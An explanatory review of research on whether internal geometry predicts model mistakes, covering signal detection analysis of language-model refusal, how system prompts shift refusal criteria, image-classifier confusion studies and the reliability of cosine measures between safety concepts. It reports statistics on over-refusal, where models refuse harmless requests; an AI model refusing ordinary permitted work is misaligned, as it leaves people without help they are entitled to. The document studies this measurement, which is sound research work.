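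*Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence* (Johannesson, 1997) describes a general version of this reply, which Nosofsky developed in 1991. In this version, asymmetries often come from properties of single items, such as familiarity or prominence, rather than from the relation between two items. An experiment in *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* fits this explanation. People rated the similarity of colour patches before and after an unrelated task that showed some colours ten times as often as others, and their ratings became more asymmetric. If frequency has a similar effect on a language model, the model may most often mistake harmless topics for the harms that appear most in its refusal training, even when a topic is equally close to several harms.

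Johannesson tried a simple model that multiplies a symmetric similarity by the ratio of the two items' prominences. On six people's ratings of all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries, this model had an average error of 0.043, compared with 0.154 for a symmetric model. But when Johannesson estimated prominence from only some of the ratings, the prominence model matched the symmetric model's best result only if no more than about 15 of the 72 were missing. That is discouraging for a held-out forecast, where a new concept's whole row and column are missing.

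Response bias can't explain every asymmetry. Tversky reports an experiment designed to rule it out, in which 32 people saw two block letters flash briefly one after the other and said only whether they were the same. They didn't name the letters, so a preference for one letter's name couldn't affect their answers. For pairs where one letter contains the other, people mistakenly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the fixed comparison letter was the fuller one and 12.4% when it was the simpler one. A bias attached to the letters themselves could still explain this difference, but that is a broader idea than a preference among responses.

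A stricter test uses three categories at once. The similarity-choice model implies that

P(B|A) × P(C|B) × P(A|C) = P(C|A) × P(B|C) × P(A|B)

because both sides contain the same three similarities and the same three biases. In the example, both products are about 0.001. The model can make B a popular response to everything, but it can't make A look like B, B like C and C like A without equally strong confusion the other way round. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, applied tests of the model's assumptions to ten published confusion matrices and found systematic violations of this symmetry condition. He concluded that the model isn't universally applicable. Anyone who uses it for a language model should therefore check the condition on known errors first. The check needs no measurement of activations, only a confusion matrix with enough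 errors in each cell.

Researchers can also get asymmetric predictions directly from activations. In *Rethinking Word Similarity*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected activations from BERT, an older language model, for many occurrences of each word and trained a classifier to identify the word from its activations. They measured similarity by the probability the classifier assigned to a wrong word. It assigned a higher probability to "animal" when given "cat" than to "cat" when given "animal", whereas cosine similarity is the same in both directions. On three sets of human similarity ratings, the classifier-based measure had rank correlations of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.44 with the ratings, compared with 0.59, 0.54 and 0.39 for cosine similarity.

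A developer could train such a classifier on safety categories before release and use its confusion matrix as the forecast. This would also provide the biases, but they would be the classifier's, and the model's own responses may have different ones. Symmetric distances are also a problem for predicting the effects of steering, because they can't explain why steering towards one behaviour might change a second more than steering towards the second changes the first.

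### Refusal as signal detection

Many safety tests record only whether the model refused or answered. With two categories and two responses, the similarity-choice model is almost the same as signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether a signal is present. Here the signal is harm, and refusing is the "yes" response.

The theory assigns every request a score. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, and in the simplest version both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The discriminability, d', is the distance between the two averages in units of that standard deviation. The model refuses every request that scores above the criterion, c, which is measured from the point halfway between the averages. If c is positive, the model refuses only requests with scores clearly on the harmful side.

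Both numbers follow from two observable rates. Let H be the share of harmful requests the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. If z converts a share into the matching position on a standard normal curve, then

d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½·[z(H) + z(F)]

At d' = 2.4, for example, harmful requests average 1.2 above the midpoint and harmless ones 1.2 below it. A criterion of 0.302 is 0.898 below the harmful average and 1.502 above the harmless one. If both groups are normally distributed, 18.5% of harmful requests fall below the criterion and 6.7% of harmless ones fall above it. The table compares these error rates with those for a higher criterion and those for a larger d'.

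| d' | c | Over-refusal | Missed harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 | 0.302 | 6.7% | 18.5% |
| 2.4 | 0.553 | 4.0% | 25.9% |
| 3.0 | 0.302 | 3.6% | 11.5% |

Raising the criterion reduces one error but increases the other, while raising d' reduces both. If models differed only in their criteria, those that refuse a larger share of harmful requests would also refuse a larger share of harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found this pattern with OR-Bench.

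The two-category choice model separates the same two quantities as signal detection theory. If F is the rate of taking A for B and H is the rate of recognising B, then half the difference between their log-odds is λd, and half their sum is the logarithm of b_B / b_A. Distance corresponds to d', and bias to c with the sign reversed. The choice model uses a logistic curve where signal detection theory uses a normal one, but this difference rarely matters much in practice.

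The best criterion depends on how common harmful requests are and on how bad each error is. Suppose that 1 request in 100 is harmful and d' is 2.4. If both errors were equally bad, the best criterion would be ln(99) / 2.4, or about 1.9, and the model would miss 76% of harmful requests. If a missed harm were 99 times as bad as an over-refusal, the best criterion would be 0. Developers and operators have to judge how bad each error is, and they can judge differently for two models with identical geometry.

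### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how much instructions change each quantity. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague phrase about safety to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases, and each level had three wordings. They ran the resulting 72 prompts on 13 models, using harmful requests from the HarmBench test set and the safe and unsafe requests from XSTest.

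They report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Family of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The criterion averaged 0.302 under prompts that put refusal first and 0.553 under prompts that put answering first, and it was lower under the refusal-first prompts for all 13 models. The table of error rates above uses these two criteria, and the study's average d' was close to 2.4. Switching a typical model from an answering-first prompt to a refusal-first prompt would therefore reduce missed harm from about 26% to 18% and raise over-refusal from about 4% to 7%.

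The family of prompt had a small but statistically significant effect on d'. The average d' was 2.46 under prompts that put answering first and 2.25 under prompts that asked for sufficient evidence, but the direction of such differences varied between models. Clearer prompts made models more willing to refuse, with c falling from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for the most detailed, but had no significant effect on d'.

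The results for the three frontier models are much less certain than those for the ten open models. Each open model received 850 requests per system prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30, all from XSTest. Only 8 of the 28 requests common to all 13 models were unsafe, so under any one prompt, changing the answer to a single unsafe request moves the rate of missed harm by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini's d' of 4.08 was the highest in the study, but it can't fairly be compared with the 3.02 of Gemma-4-31B, which was also tested on HarmBench. The main result doesn't depend on the frontier models. The family of prompt had an effect of 0.063 on d' and 0.360 on c for the ten open models alone, and 0.060 and 0.215 for all 13 models on the 28 shared requests.

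The scoring is a more serious weakness. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only plain refusals, so a model that declined a harmful request and offered a safe alternative was scored as having missed it. Their automated judge, a small Llama model, also had trouble recognising such replies, and agreed with a human rater on only 5 of the 27 responses the rater labelled as safe help. A prompt that led a model to offer alternatives instead of refusing flatly could therefore appear to raise the criterion or lower d', even if the model was no less safe.

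System prompts also changed which kind of response models gave. For example, prompts that favoured clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, and prompts that favoured safe help raised the share of safe-help replies from 2.77% to 6.75%. In the similarity-choice model, each increase would correspond to a higher b_j for one column of the table.

### Sensitivity and criterion in decisions to act

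In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation outside refusal, in how models decide whether to take an action at all. On a test of when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

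To compare criteria on a common scale, the researchers wrote questions such as whether to use a humidifier when a room is very dry, or when it is dangerously wet. They used a fixed rule to score each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brings the room to normal. They then measured a model's sensitivity, which is how steeply its rate of "yes" answers rises with this score, and its criterion, which is the score at which that rate passes one half.

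Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, and the ranking agreed with d' on three of four other tests of when to act. The criterion was much less predictable. Across models, its correlation with the criterion on the tool-calling test was −0.01. Two same-size releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 (reluctant to act) and −1.10 (ready to act). For refusal, this suggests that a previous version's error table could be a poor guide to a new version's overall caution, even if it is a good guide to which subjects cause errors.

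The criterion can also move without a change in sensitivity. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had been steered towards acting. All four became more likely to act, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity, though the data couldn't rule out a modest change in two of them. Training on the correct answers sharply raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. Further training can therefore make an old measurement of d' outdated, while a small adjustment may change the error rates and leave d' almost unchanged.

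One of their results is evidence against a smooth link between distance and behaviour. Models were no more likely to approve an action that helped a lot than one that helped a little. The rate of "yes" answers jumped once, between −1 and 0, and was roughly flat on either side. If refusal works like this, distance from the boundary between harmful and harmless would predict errors only very close to that boundary.

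### The part that distance can forecast

The distance between harmful and harmless requests can at best predict d', which is itself a distance. The criterion depends partly on the model's training and partly on instructions that an operator may write months after release. A developer can therefore forecast the trade-off between the two errors more reliably than either error rate before release.

An operator could estimate the criterion with a small test that uses only harmless requests, which are easy to collect. If the geometry implies a d' of 2.4 and the model refuses 4% of harmless requests under the operator's own system prompt, the criterion is about 0.55 and the expected rate of missed harm is about 26%. This calculation assumes two normal distributions with equal spread, which Gupta and Tanwisuth also assume without testing.

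It takes less information to predict which harmless subjects a model will refuse most often. Suppose two subjects have the same spread of scores, and their averages are 1 and 2 units below the model's refusal threshold. The model refuses 15.9% of requests about the first and 2.3% of requests about the second. If a new system prompt raises the threshold by 0.25, the rates fall to 10.6% and 1.2%, and their order stays the same. But an instruction about a single subject can change the order. If a pharmacy tells its assistant to answer every question about doses, medicines could go from the most refused subject to the least, and distances measured before release would not have shown this.

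## Has internal geometry predicted the mistakes of image classifiers?

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, so researchers can fill in its confusion matrix by counting its answers on labelled test pictures. The errors are spread very unevenly across pairs of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, has ten classes and so 45 pairs. *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that confused cats and dogs 8.1% of the time and its next most confused pair 2.5% of the time. A newer classifier, in *ShiftGuard* (2026), shows the same pattern. It mistook 67 dogs for cats and 66 cats for dogs, and its next most common error was mistaking a cat for a bird, which it did 28 times.

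Zhong and colleagues suggest that cats and dogs are very close together in the network's representation because they share many features. Several groups have tested whether such closeness predicts errors in general.

### Flagging pairs from neuron activity

Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, built a tool called DeepInspect that flags pairs of classes a network is likely to confuse. It runs a set of pictures through the network and records how often each neuron's output exceeds 0.5 for each class. These frequencies form the class's profile, and the distance between classes a and b is

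d(a, b) = √ Σ_i [ P(neuron i active | a) − P(neuron i active | b) ]²

where the sum covers every neuron. For example, suppose a network has three neurons, which are active for 90%, 60% and 10% of cats, 80%, 70% and 20% of dogs, and 10%, 20% and 90% of trucks. The distance is 0.17 between cats and dogs and 1.2 between cats and trucks.

Tian and colleagues tested eight networks. For each pair of classes, a and b, they averaged the rate at which the network mistook a for b and the rate at which it mistook b for a. They counted a pair as confused if its average was more than one standard deviation above the mean for all pairs. DeepInspect flagged the pairs whose distance was more than one standard deviation below the mean. The researchers compared it with random guessing and with a simpler distance computed only from the weights in the network's last layer.

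The table gives results for three of the networks. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that the network confused, and recall is the share of confused pairs that the method flagged. The last column gives the precision when each method flags only 1% of pairs. For the two distance methods, these are the closest 1%.

| Pictures | Method | Precision | Recall | Precision, 1% of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
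| COCO (80 classes) | DeepInspect | 35.0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| | Last-layer weights | 24.8% | 70.8% | 83.9% |
| | Random | 5.6% | 12.4% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | DeepInspect | 26.1% | 71.8% | 79.6% |
| | Last-layer weights | 15.5% | 38.7% | 44.9% |
| | Random | 5.7% | 15.7% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | DeepInspect | 5.4% | 61.7% | 21.5% |
| | Last-layer weights | 4.9% | 52.7% | 31.9% |
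| | Random | 1.3% | 14.8% | 1.3% |

Both distances did far better than chance. Precision on ImageNet was low partly because of the cutoff. DeepInspect flagged 73,971 pairs, but the network confused only about 6,500, so even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of about 9%.

DeepInspect's results are partly circular, however. Tian and colleagues grouped pictures by the label the network gave them, because a customer testing a network may not have correct labels, and they counted errors on the same pictures. A picture of a cat that the network labels as a dog therefore contributes to the profile for dogs and probably pulls it towards the profile for cats. The problem is worse for COCO, where a photo can have several labels and a confusion means that the network reports two objects when only one is there. If the network wrongly reports a mouse next to a keyboard, that photo counts towards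 both profiles and makes them more alike.

On COCO's training photos, DeepInspect's distances closely tracked how often two objects appear together (rank correlation 0.96). Counting shared photos might have flagged nearly the same pairs, but Tian and colleagues didn't include that method in their comparison.

The last-layer weights are better evidence because a developer can use them to predict confusions before showing the network any test pictures. Among the 1% of ImageNet class pairs whose weights were closest, the network confused 31.9%, about 24 times the rate for random pairs.

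### Reading similarity from the last layer

DeepInspect is now mainly of historical interest, and most later work uses weights or averaged features instead of counts of active neurons. Weights help predict mistakes because of how a classifier's last layer scores classes. The layer has one list of weights for each class. It multiplies each feature of the picture by the matching weight and adds up the results, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction. If two classes have nearly the same weights, they get nearly the same score for any picture, so a small change in the picture can switch the prediction from one to the other.

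*Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Learning* (Stretcu, Platanios and colleagues, 2021) used this similarity to improve training. A small network learned to sort coloured shapes into broad groups before learning the 30 individual classes. Grouping classes with similar weights raised accuracy from 39.4% to 55.0%, and grouping classes that an earlier network had confused raised it to 52.7%. Random groups made almost no difference (39.0%). The paper also found that class similarities are mostly the same across networks, even after brief training on part of the data. A forecast therefore needs less computation, but another network's errors may also predict a new network's errors quite well without any geometry.

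Zhong and colleagues tried to repair the confusions they found. One of their methods retrains the network with an extra term that acts on the centres of the confused classes in representation space. Another leaves the representation unchanged and multiplies the network's output for those classes by a number below 1, much like lowering a response bias in the similarity-choice model. More recently, *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity* (2025) used similarity between a network's own classes to improve a method that returns a set of likely labels instead of one, and found that random similarities made the results worse.

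### When weights, features and errors agree

Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, tracked the similarity between classes during training. They trained six networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, for 400 epochs (passes through the training data) on 100 classes from ImageNet. They built one table of class similarity from the last layer's weights, one from the average features of each class's images, and one from the confusion matrix. To compare two tables, they rescaled the entries to between 0 and 1 and computed their cosine similarity.

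The weights and the averaged features agreed closely. In the one network where Filus and Żarski checked, the cosine between their tables stayed between 0.92 and 0.95 from epoch 7 to epoch 299. This is weaker evidence of agreement than a correlation of the same size, because tables of positive numbers always have a positive cosine, even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated tables with entries spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a cosine of about 0.75.

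The agreement between the weights and the confusion matrix rose quickly during training, peaked around epoch 25, then fell somewhat and settled. After five epochs, the weights of one convolutional network, ResNet18, already separated animals from artificial objects, but its errors didn't show the same split until about epoch 25.

Filus and Żarski attribute the later fall to the shrinking number of mistakes, which leaves most cells of the confusion matrix nearly empty. The kind of mistake also changes. At epoch 5, one network classified a missile as a dalmatian. At epoch 50, it mostly confused similar dog breeds with each other or parallel bars with a horizontal bar. By epoch 299, class distances couldn't predict many of its errors because they involved odd pictures, such as a dog hidden in a plastic box, or wrong labels, such as a frying pan labelled as a wok.

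The weights can also lose information as training continues. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training goes on long after a network fits its training data, the features of each class shrink towards their average, and the averages and the last-layer weights converge to the same arrangement. This explains why the two tables agree. But *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) explains that every pair of classes is equally far apart in that arrangement. With ten classes, every pair would have a cosine of −1/9, so distance could not predict which pair the network confuses.

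Real networks keep some finer structure within each labeled class. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) describes training a network on CIFAR-10 with pairs of classes merged, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. Full collapse would have made airplanes and dogs indistinguishable in the last layer, but the measured distances only partly matched this prediction. Pairwise distances are still likely to become less informative the harder a developer trains a network on its final decision.

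Even an informative distance may not reflect a resemblance between the things themselves. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) linked each class to the classes with the most similar weights and checked how many of these links also appeared in a similar map of the errors. One network placed coral reefs close to a reef fish called the rock beauty, probably because the two appear in the same photos. Another placed robins close to stages, perhaps because some instruments look like branches. The two maps matched better in networks whose links joined more closely related classes, such as two kinds of dog rather than two kinds of object.

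Word meanings alone might predict these mistakes as well as the network's weights do. Filus and Żarski also ranked classes by their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Late in training, a wrong answer was on average about a quarter of the way down the list of classes ordered by closeness to the right one, whereas random errors would average halfway. They used WordNet to judge how sensible the mistakes were rather than to predict them, but it is an obvious baseline for a forecast based on the weights.

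Nearly all of these comparisons ignore the direction of the error. Tian and colleagues averaged the two error rates for each pair, and the cosine between two weight vectors is the same in either order. Direction hardly matters for cats and dogs, which networks confuse about equally both ways, but it would matter for refusal.

Distance also predicts mistakes less well for single pictures than for classes. *ShiftGuard* compares ways to detect which answers are wrong. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Feature distance scored 0.822, and the network's confidence in its answer scored 0.923. Combining the two was worse than using confidence alone.

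### Forecasting how well a network transfers

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, used geometry to predict failures on pictures of new classes. They took the idea of a marker from medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone knew how the body processes it. Each of their markers is a single number computed from a network and the kind of data it trained on, without any of the new data.

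Their main markers come from a theory called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), which treats the features of each class's pictures as a cloud of points. It asks how many dimensions the network needs to keep the clouds apart. Suppose somebody projects the clouds onto a random space with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension, N, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary can still separate the classes at least half the time. For P classes,

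N = P·D / [ Ψ·(1 + 1/R²) ]

The effective dimension, D, is roughly the number of independent ways in which pictures of the same class differ. The effective radius, R, is the spread of a class's cloud of points relative to the distance of its center from the origin. The effective utility, Ψ, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network makes its clouds tighter without making them easier to separate. All three give more weight to the points that matter most for drawing the boundary between classes.

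With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is 20 / 1.8, or about 11. Halving D reduces N to 5.6, and halving R instead reduces it to 4.4. A lower dimension therefore makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it also predicts worse performance on new classes. They suggest that a network with a lower dimension relies on too few features, such as recognising cows by the grass around them.

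They first trained networks from several families on CIFAR-10. For each architecture, they used all 96 combinations of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), three random seeds and two training algorithms. They then froze each network's features, trained a new linear classifier on top to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and measured its accuracy.

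Effective dimension and utility correlated strongly with this accuracy across architectures, training algorithms and datasets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself correlated with it only weakly and inconsistently. This comparison somewhat favours geometry, because all the networks scored between 88% and 95% on CIFAR-10, which is too narrow a range to explain much. The markers also apply only to networks that have learned their task, since untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalize badly.

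The result reversed when the classes stayed the same but noise, fog or pixelation degraded the pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures was then the best predictor. This case is arguably closer to a language model processing familiar concepts in unfamiliar wording.

### The test on published networks

Chou and colleagues then applied their markers to 20 architectures from PyTorch, a software library. Each comes with an older set of weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. When dimension and utility were both clearly higher for one set, they predicted it would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. For example, the newer weights of one network, RegNet X 1.6GF, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered its effective dimension from 11.35 to 9.19. Its accuracy on aircraft fell from 40.4% to 23.0%, and the older weights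 did better on eight of the nine datasets.

The markers gave a clear result for 14 architectures, and 92 of the 126 predictions (73%) were right. Chou and colleagues report that choosing the more accurate weights was right only 37% of the time. Other geometric markers and combinations were right 62% to 76% of the time, so the GLUE pair was not the only good predictor.

Accuracy is a weak baseline here because it did worse than a coin toss. A stronger baseline, which can be calculated from the published results, is to always choose the older weights. The markers favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 cases, and this rule would have been right 85 times out of 126 (67%). The markers made only seven more correct predictions than the rule, all from the one architecture where they favoured the newer weights.

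The predictions were also less accurate for vision transformers, whose design is closer to a language model's, than for convolutional networks. They were right in 80 of 99 cases (81%) for the 11 convolutional networks, but in only 12 of 27 (44%) for the three vision transformers. Three architectures are too few to show that the markers fail on transformers, but the result gives little reason to expect them to work on language models. Chou and colleagues leave extending the work to language as an open problem.

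These markers predict how well a whole network transfers to new classes, not which pair of classes it will confuse. A developer could use them to choose between two versions of a network, but not to find out whether either version confuses mushrooms with corals. The theory could in principle give an answer for each pair. Chou and colleagues computed the markers on two classes at a time, but they combined the results from 100 random samples into one figure for the whole network and didn't compare the figures for individual pairs with errors.

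### What is different in a language model

An image classifier's label, such as "dog", is either right or wrong, but a language model responds in free text, so researchers have to decide which responses count as confusions. The number of confusions therefore depends on how they score the responses, as it did with XSTest.

Language models also have no fixed list of request types to distinguish, whereas CIFAR-10's creators chose ten labels, which give 45 pairs. A language model's last layer has a list of weights for each token, such as "sorry", but none for concepts such as self-harm or medical advice. The method that needs no test data therefore can't be applied directly. Researchers would have to choose the concepts, collect examples of each and average the activations. Filus and Żarski did this for CLIP and DINOv2, two image networks without a class layer. The resulting similarities resembled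 those of ordinary classifiers, but neither network had a confusion matrix to compare them with.

The most important difference between image classifiers and language models is how they learn to make decisions. In a classifier, the same labels shape the features and the last layer together, so distances between classes are closely tied to the rule that separates them. A language model learns most of its concepts by predicting text, and developers later train it to refuse. Two concepts may be close because people write about them together, as with the coral reef and its fish, even though later training has taught the model to treat them differently.

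The linear classifiers that Chou and colleagues trained on frozen features are a closer parallel, because they also learn a decision after the features are fixed. Comparing the classifiers' confusion matrices with distances in the frozen features would be an easy way to test whether geometry predicts errors under these conditions.

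## How is the distance between two safety concepts measured inside a language model, and can the number be trusted?

Researchers can compute the distance between two concepts in a language model with several methods, which often give different results. The results also depend on the choice of prompts, layer and token. A single cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that a model will confuse two concepts, but a few quick checks can show whether the number reflects the concepts at all.

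### Five measures

The two-dimensional example of self-harm, medicines and cooking shows how much the distance depends on the formula. The three concepts again have averages of (4, 5), (5, 4) and (5, −2), ordinary prompts average (1, 1), and the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 4.

| Measure | Self-harm and medicines | Self-harm and cooking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine between differences in means | 0.96 | 0 |
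| Cosine between probe weights | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Distance between averages, in units of spread | 1.1 | 3.6 |

Every measure puts medicines closer to self-harm than cooking, but the measures disagree widely about how close cooking is.

The cosine between two difference-in-means vectors depends only on their directions. If the vectors for complaints about a neighbour and threats against a neighbour point in the same direction, their cosine is 1, even if one vector is ten times as long as the other. The cosine also doesn't measure how much prompts about the same concept vary.

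Probe weights account for that variation, but a probe can also detect anything that happens to accompany the concept in its training prompts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of a probe for French that learns to detect text about men because the French samples are mostly about men.

Whitening rescales the space so that the spread is the same in every direction. Here it halves the second coordinate, so self-harm becomes (3, 2) and cooking becomes (4, −1.5), and the ordinary cosine between them is then 0.58. The same number comes from the probe weights w if the cosine includes the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how the coordinates vary together:

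cos(A, B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √( w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B )

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses this version because directions in which activations hardly vary can add noise to an ordinary cosine. With Σ computed from the test data, the measure predicted a probe's transfer to new data much better than the ordinary cosine did. However, according to *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026), the measure needs labelled examples of the new data and works markedly less well for difference-in-means directions.

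The fourth measure compares two concepts without a baseline. The averages for self-harm and medicines differ by (1, −1). Dividing by the standard deviations, 1 and 2, gives (1, −0.5), which has a length of 1.12. If both concepts are normally distributed with the same spread, this length is the d' of the best linear classifier, and a boundary halfway between them would misclassify 29% of each. For cooking, the figure is 3%. This measure is the best suited to forecasting confusion, but it doesn't show whether two concepts differ in topic or in harmfulness. It is also hard to estimate, because the covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

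A fifth measure uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. If self-harm prompts activate 40 features, medicine prompts activate 50, and 30 of them are the same, the overlap is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30), or 0.5. But some features are active for nearly every prompt. If 20 of the 30 shared features are of this kind, leaving them out reduces the overlap to 10 / (20 + 30 − 10), or 0.25.

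Overlap doesn't measure how strongly each feature is active, and it changes with the size of the autoencoder, since a larger one may split one feature into several. Overlap also isn't fully independent of angles. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that features that occur together also tend to lie close together, with features for mathematics and code forming one region.

### Why training doesn't settle which cosine is right

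A language model chooses its next token by multiplying its final activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A larger product makes a token more probable, and the vectors affect the choice only through these products. Suppose we triple the first coordinate of every token vector and divide the first coordinate of every final activation by three. Every product stays the same, so the model writes the same text. But two directions between token vectors that were (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8.

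Park and colleagues conclude that training can't favour one of these versions, because training depends only on the probabilities. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that claims about concepts as directions differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Park and colleagues propose choosing the scale so that concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman, are perpendicular. They call a product of two vectors with this property a causal inner product, and they estimate it by whitening with the covariance of the token vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, most pairs among 27 concepts came out nearly perpendicular, and many of the exceptions made sense, such as pairs of languages. When they steered the model by adding the male-to-female direction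 to prompts such as "Long live the", "queen" became more likely relative to "king", but the choice between "king" and "King" wasn't affected.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost everything perpendicular. The same method made joy and sadness perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. It gave the same result for categories of random objects and even for untrained token vectors. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, so any invented grouping of tokens would pass the test. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but the result still holds approximately.

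The objection doesn't undermine the steering result, which concerns the model's output. But it means a whitened cosine near 0 is poor evidence that a model distinguishes two concepts. The causal inner product is also hard to apply to safety, because it requires concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. No such pair captures the difference between a question about a medicine and a request for a self-harm method. Park and colleagues leave open how their method applies to the middle layers, where researchers often look for safety concepts.

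### Baselines, noise and chance

Two unrelated concepts can appear similar because a researcher subtracts the same baseline from both. Let a, b and s be perpendicular vectors of length 1, where a and b are the averages for two concepts and s is the average for harmless prompts. The two directions are a − s and b − s, and their product is

(a − s)·(b − s) = a·b − a·s − b·s + s·s = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

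Each direction has a length of √2, so the cosine is 1/2. The concepts have nothing in common, but the cosine is positive because both directions point away from s. The cosine grows with the length of s, and reaches 9/10 when that length is 3.

Giving each concept its own baseline avoids this problem. If the baselines are perpendicular to each other and to the concepts, the cosine returns to 0. Measuring the distance between the averages directly also avoids it, because the shared baseline s cancels out and (a − s) − (b − s) = a − b.

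Noise usually has the opposite effect. A researcher who estimates the same direction twice, from separate sets of prompts, will get two slightly different answers. The expected cosine between them is the direction's reliability. Suppose the true direction has length 1 and the noise in each estimate has a squared length of 2/3. In thousands of dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to everything else, so it makes the estimates longer without making them more alike. Two estimates of the same direction then have a cosine of 1 / (1 + 2/3), or 0.6. In general,

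observed cosine = true cosine × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two concepts have a true cosine of 0.8 and both directions have a reliability of 0.6, the observed cosine is only 0.48. Four times as many prompts would cut the squared noise to 1/6 of the squared signal, raising the reliability to 0.86 and the observed cosine to 0.69.

Uneven reliability can make the more distant of two pairs look closer. Suppose the self-harm direction has a reliability of 0.9. The medicines direction has a true cosine of 0.8 with it but a reliability of only 0.4, so the observed cosine is 0.48. The eating disorders direction has a true cosine of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9, so the observed cosine is 0.54, and eating disorders wrongly appear closer to self-harm than medicines do. Dividing each observed cosine by the square root in the formula corrects this, but only if the two estimates also use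 separate baseline prompts. An error in a shared baseline shifts every direction the same way, which raises their cosines.

Some similarity also arises by chance. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 would be highly significant if activations varied equally in all directions. But activations vary more in some directions than in others, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. With 100 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 could easily arise by chance. A researcher can measure the chance level directly by splitting ordinary prompts into random groups and computing the cosines between the resulting directions.

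### Fifty-five kinds of harm on one axis

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) measured 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each kind, they trained a linear probe to tell ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary ones. The ordinary prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and were the same for every kind of harm.

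They then counted how many perpendicular axes it took to account for 95% of the variance in the 55 sets of probe weights. One axis was enough in every layer except the second-to-last. If the sets of weights have similar lengths, this means a typical pair has a cosine of about 0.95.

Shah and colleagues also clustered the probe weights and compared the clusters with the harmful dataset's broader categories. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The index averaged 0.0003 across the layers and never exceeded 0.072. Taken at face value, these results mean that the model represents employment scams and weapons almost identically, and that distance can't predict which kinds of harm the model will confuse.

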